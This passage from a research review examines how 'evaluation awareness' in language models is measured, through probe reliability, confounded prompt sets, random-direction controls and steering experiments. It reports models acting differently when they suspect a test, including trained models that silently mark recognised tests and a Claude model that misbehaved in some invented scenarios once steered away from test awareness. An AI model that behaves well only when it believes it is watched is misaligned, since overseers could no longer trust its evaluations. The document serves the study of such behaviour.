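Using more tasks cannot reduce the last two terms, because they are confounds present in every pair. A single task already gave a direction with a similarity of 0.9925 to the one from the full set. Using more framings on both sides would reduce these terms, but it would not remove anything that all test framings share, such as words about supervision and grading.

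### Why more framings help and more test items do not

Noël used generalizability theory to work out how well a score measures a model. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices. An exam mark, for example, depends on the questions and the examiner as well as the student. The theory splits the variation in marks among these sources, much as the analysis of the month puzzles split activations, and uses the result to predict how reliable a different design would be.

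Here the models take the place of the students. If a study averages over $k$ framing pairs and $n$ sets of test items, the reliability of its comparison between models is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}$$

The term $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models that holds across framings and items. The interaction terms $\sigma_{mw}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measure how much the differences between models change with the framing and with the items, respectively, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. The formula omits the effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that effect leaves their ranking unchanged. The result is 1 if the comparison would come out the same with any framings and items, and 0 if it depends on them entirely.

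Suppose that the four variances are 1, 12, 1 and 6. These are invented numbers:

| Framing pairs | Sets of items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.82 |

More items shrink the last two terms but leave the 12 untouched. More framings divide the 12 by $k$.

Noël's estimates for Qwen2.5 follow the same pattern. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and items. A study with one framing pair and one set of items has a reliability of 0.018. Adding items without limit would raise this only to 0.021, while adding framings without limit would raise it to 0.541. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score.

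The model's share depends on which models are in the study, and four versions of Qwen2.5 may not differ much in evaluation awareness. With so few models, the estimate is also imprecise. Both the share and the reliability were higher for Qwen3 (3.2% and 0.067) and OLMo-2 (13.1% and 0.263), but the reliabilities were still well below the conventional standard of 0.80. In all three families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the differences between the models.

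The number of framing pairs a study needs is uncertain for the same reason. Noël calculates that about nine pairs would reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, and the estimates for OLMo-2 give ten. With the differences measured in Qwen2.5, no number of pairs would be enough without more test items.

Details of the processing matter too. Noël wrote 12 versions of the published procedure that all fit its description but differed in details such as whether the average included blank tokens and how the file marked line endings. In an analysis that included these versions, the differences among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

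### Surface words and meaningless directions

The 400 prompts used for scoring also have a problem, because the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions while the ordinary ones are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier only on which of 725 words each prompt contained, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on unseen prompts. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues had checked two surface cues, length and special characters, but these were much weaker than the words.

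This shows that a high score on this benchmark doesn't require knowledge of what a test is. It doesn't show that the probes use the words, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of these prompts and the probes were not.

In Qwen 2.5 14B, one of the models Manek tested, the probe can hardly have used anything except which tokens the prompt contains and how often each appears. The probe did best at the first of 48 layers, where Manek recorded the activations before the attention step and averaged them over the prompt. No information has passed between tokens at that point, so the average depends only on the tokens themselves. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.754. Token frequencies explain this result better than Manek's tentative suggestion that larger models represent the test context more abstractly and so make it available earlier.

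Noël also measured how well a direction with no meaning would do. The control keeps the published procedure and the 204 pairs that Manek released, but reverses the subtraction for a random selection of them:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two members of pair $i$. With the signs mixed, the direction no longer points from ordinary use to tests.

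Manek's released code contained two prompt layouts and didn't record which one had produced the results, so Noël tried both on four Qwen models. The meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. The published value was at least two standard deviations above the control in only three of the eight comparisons, and no model reached that margin with both layouts. A similar check that included refusal directions found a clear margin in only 3 of 11 cases, so the problem isn't limited to evaluation awareness.

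A meaningless direction can score this well because the two groups of prompts differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them a little. The score is also the best result from dozens of layers, and a separation counts as a success whichever group comes out higher. Nguyen and colleagues' random direction scored only 0.517, but they tested it at a single layer. The right comparison is therefore a meaningless direction scored the same way as the real one.

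Noël corrected the trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported by estimating how much of each score came from picking the best layer and subtracting it. The correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Nobody has applied the control with reversed pairs to these results, because it would have required running 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The trend seems real for the prompts that Chaudhary and colleagues used, but they used only one kind of contrast, and Noël's experiment shows that other kinds can reverse the sign.

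Manek's main finding, that the layer with the highest AUROC comes earlier in larger models, did not hold up. AUROC is nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the test items moved the best layer by a median of 26% of the model's depth, and by up to 83%.

### Steering with matched descriptions of the situation

Steering avoids the problem with the 400 prompts because it is judged by what the model does rather than by how well a direction sorts a benchmark. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model adds type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it treats a situation as an evaluation, and it treats any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Hua and colleagues built a direction from 16 matched pairs of prompts, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user"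 and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Steering towards the real user made the model write fewer type hints.

This is good causal evidence, since type hints have nothing to do with the wording of the pairs. But the researchers created the link between tests and type hints by training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models change their behaviour in tests.

Donnelly and colleagues used the same 16 pairs on a model that they had trained to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test. They trained it not to mention the test in its reasoning, so the symbol serves as a label for silent recognition. These are the percentages of answers that contained it:

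| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards a test | Steered towards ordinary use | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, an exam benchmark | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

Steering worked both ways, though less well than telling the model. However, the same direction poorly predicted when the symbol would appear without steering. Its median AUROC across four sets of prompts was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 0.931 on one set, but the opening word of the prompt ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol even better on that set, at 0.973. The best probe trained on the original model's reasoning had a somewhat higher median, 0.661. The direction can therefore change the behaviour but does not reliably predict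 it, which is also true of the best steering directions for deception.

The symbol may not be a pure label either. Without steering, it appeared in almost every answer to an exam question but in few answers to harmful requests, although both come from tests. Its appearance therefore also depends on the exam format, unless the prompt denies that there is a test. Telling the model that it was deployed left the symbol's rate on MMLU at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that this isn't a contradiction, because developers can also test a deployed model.

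Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied the 16 pairs to six models not trained to react to tests. They examined whether the models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use, whether they mention it, and whether steering changes how often they do.

At the best layer, the direction separated prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK from WildChat conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5, the level expected by chance. But the two sets also differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these differences because the pairs were matched. Noël's results weaken this argument, because different framings around identical tasks still produced very different directions. Reversing some of the 16 pairs at random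 would be a more demanding control.

The direction did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. A judge model scored each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). In all six models, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. The correlation between this score and the direction stayed below 0.19 at every layer, about the same as for random directions.

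Steering towards the evaluator nevertheless raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. This is weaker evidence of recognition than the type hints, because the test side of the pairs mentions an evaluator, and adding a direction can simply make a model talk about the topic of the prompt, as GPT-2-XL did with weddings. Heidari and colleagues also do not describe a random-direction control for the steering.

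The best evidence that recognising a test affects safety comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025). Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. In more than 80% of them, the model said it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved in any of them. Anthropic then steered the model away from directions related to tests and fiction. Some of these directions came from a sparse autoencoder, and four each came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

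Steering against each of these directions made the model mention tests less often, and with some of them it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Ten random features from the sparse autoencoder reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour. This control is stronger than those in the other steering studies, but it suits the autoencoder features better than the directions from prompt pairs. The random features had the same length as the other autoencoder features, while the directions from prompt pairs varied in length, so some may have disturbed the model more.

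The effect also depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic could not rule out that the directions represented something about ethical behaviour as well as awareness of tests. It considered this less likely because the prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct, but directions can also represent things that the prompts don't mention.

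The result did not carry over to a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the same kind of steering made this model mention tests less often but had little effect on its misbehaviour. Hua guesses that different training had made the model rely less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well. A reader pointed out that steering may make a model less willing to mention a test without making it less aware of one.

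### What is known about the probes and about the models

The evidence about the measurement method is fairly strong. A score from one framing pair can't support a ranking of models or a claim about how evaluation awareness changes with size, because another reasonable framing may reverse the result. A high AUROC on the usual 400 prompts is weak evidence of awareness, since the prompts can be separated by their words alone and meaningless directions do almost as well. Noël's exact percentages may not apply to other models, but framing mattered in all three model families.

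Less is known about the models themselves. Telling a model that it is being tested, or that it isn't, can change its behaviour a great deal, and so can directions built from such statements. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of these interventions affected whether the model misbehaved, but random features did not. These results do not show that a model uses the same direction when it works out for itself that a situation is artificial, and the fact that the 16-pair direction failed to predict the symbol suggests that it may not. Noël's critique concerns only the method of measuring evaluation awareness, so it does not show that models lack it.

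A better pair of prompts is hard to write. Another reader suggested to Hua that researchers take real user requests and write tests that imitate them as closely as possible. Hua thought this reasonable but guessed that the open models of the time could not tell the two apart from such subtle hints. If a model can't tell them apart, researchers won't find recognition of the test in its activations. Announcing the test in the prompt doesn't solve this, because the contrast then measures how the model responds to the announcement.
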